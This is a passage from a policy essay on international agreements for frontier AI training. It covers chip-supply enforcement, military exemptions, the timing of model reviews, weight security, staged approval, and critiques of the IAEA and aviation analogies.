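But a factory that sold morphine to smugglers or made CFCs in secret did not harm itself either. The narcotics and ozone treaties rely on suppliers and trading partners instead, and an AI agreement could do the same through chips. Suppose that an unapproved run is worth *G* to a developer, and that losing access to new chips costs it *L* a year. If there is a probability *p* that the suppliers find out, they have to cut it off for more than

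*G* / (*p* × *L*)

years to make cheating unprofitable. If *G* is $2 billion, *L* is $1 billion a year and *p* is one half, the cut-off must last more than four years. With so few developers and suppliers, it would at least be clear whom to cut off, but the suppliers' governments would have to accept the lost sales for the whole period.

A government might also restrain its developers out of fear for its own population. Finke assumes that signatories would regard AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war in the 1960s. Few governments have acted as if they believe this, so an agreement that depends on that belief would have to wait until more of them do.

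### Military training runs

Trager and colleagues exclude military and intelligence projects from their proposal. They expect serious risks to appear first in private companies, and think civilian rules could serve as a trial for military ones. But the same general-purpose model can write a company's software and help an army plan an attack, so a government could avoid review by calling a training run military, much as the ITU's military exemption lets states keep radio installations outside most of its rules.

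An agreement could instead include military models, as Scholefield and colleagues would ideally do, or apply its limits to governments as well as companies, as the treaty draft does. Armed forces would resist letting foreigners examine their models. Under the narcotics rules, a government need not justify the morphine it reserves for its armed forces, but the quantity still counts towards its total. An AI agreement could count military computing power in the same way, without requiring governments to reveal what the chips were doing. That would limit the size of secret projects, but nobody outside the government could judge how dangerous they were.

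### Reviewing a model in time

Decisions on seabed applications and methyl bromide exemptions took months or years, while AI developers often replace their models within weeks or months. Delay also affects competition between countries. Finke uses an estimate that puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-month review that applied only to American developers would use up most of that lead.

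Each review can build on work already done. Trager and colleagues would license developers and data centres separately, so reviewers would already know about a company's security and past conduct. In the treaty draft, the agency also approves a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance. Belfield points out that companies spend a long time planning a frontier run, and the review could happen then. The WHO similarly accepted vaccine data in instalments.

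Speed matters more because a finished model can be copied. Regulators can recall a medicine that turns out to be bad, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers set during training) once they leave the developer's control, as Biometric Update notes. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more people could use a stolen copy than could train the model themselves. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop organised cybercriminals. Refusing a licence at release might therefore be too late, because the model could already have been stolen.

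The usual proposal is to require approval before training, but reviewers then know only the size of the training run, the data and the developer's predictions. Belfield acknowledges that people often discover what a model can do only after training. Regulators who refuse approval before training may therefore block a harmless model, but if they wait until after training, a refusal may fail to contain a dangerous one.

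Approval in stages would reduce this problem. The Seabed Authority approves exploration and mining separately, and an AI body could likewise approve the start of a training run, test the model at set points and decide again before release. The weights would need secure storage from the start, because someone could steal a half-trained model too.

### Do such comparisons mislead?

Some critics reject the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) altogether. Belfield answers three of their objections:

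- **States do not agree on the danger, as they did about nuclear weapons.** He replies that leading governments already see frontier AI as a possible security threat, and that testing will produce better evidence.
- **AI is software, while uranium is a physical material.** He agrees that a finished model is intangible, but training one takes costly equipment.
- **The IAEA itself has failed.** He answers that most assessments consider it successful at setting safeguards and detecting violations.

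His first reply looks weaker after 2026, when governments had far more evidence of AI incidents but President Trump still opposed strong regulation. His second depends on frontier training remaining expensive and concentrated. Belfield admits his designs would be much less convincing if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, changed this. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian foreign-policy researcher, also considers an AI version of the IAEA unlikely, because the spread of the technology is hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

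People can also choose an analogy to suit the policy they already want. Nuclear weapons suggest secrecy and strict control, while aviation suggests common standards for a growing industry. Regroup Playbook argues for the aviation analogy because AI, like air travel, is already part of daily life, whereas governments tightly restricted access to nuclear technology from the start. That fairly describes how people use AI, but most users will never train a frontier model.

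A comparison is more useful if it concerns one mechanism and the conditions that made it work. Paired permits, for example, need a second government with a reason to check, and a training run in the developer's own country would not involve one. The failure of one analogy does not make every other comparison useless.

Even if the analogy with existing bodies is sound, the lack of adequate verification technology is a separate obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that international proposals, including Belfield's and the conditional treaty, rely on verification tools that are not yet good enough for governments to use. Inspectors could do some of this work in person, but that would cost more and give them more access to company secrets.

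A regulator could do without many of these tools if developers only had to notify it. Biometric Update describes a November 2026 paper in which Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes notification for models with serious hacking abilities. Developers would confidentially notify a regulator, assess the risks and restrict access where necessary. Governments could probably agree on this more easily than on licensing, but developers would not have to wait for permission.
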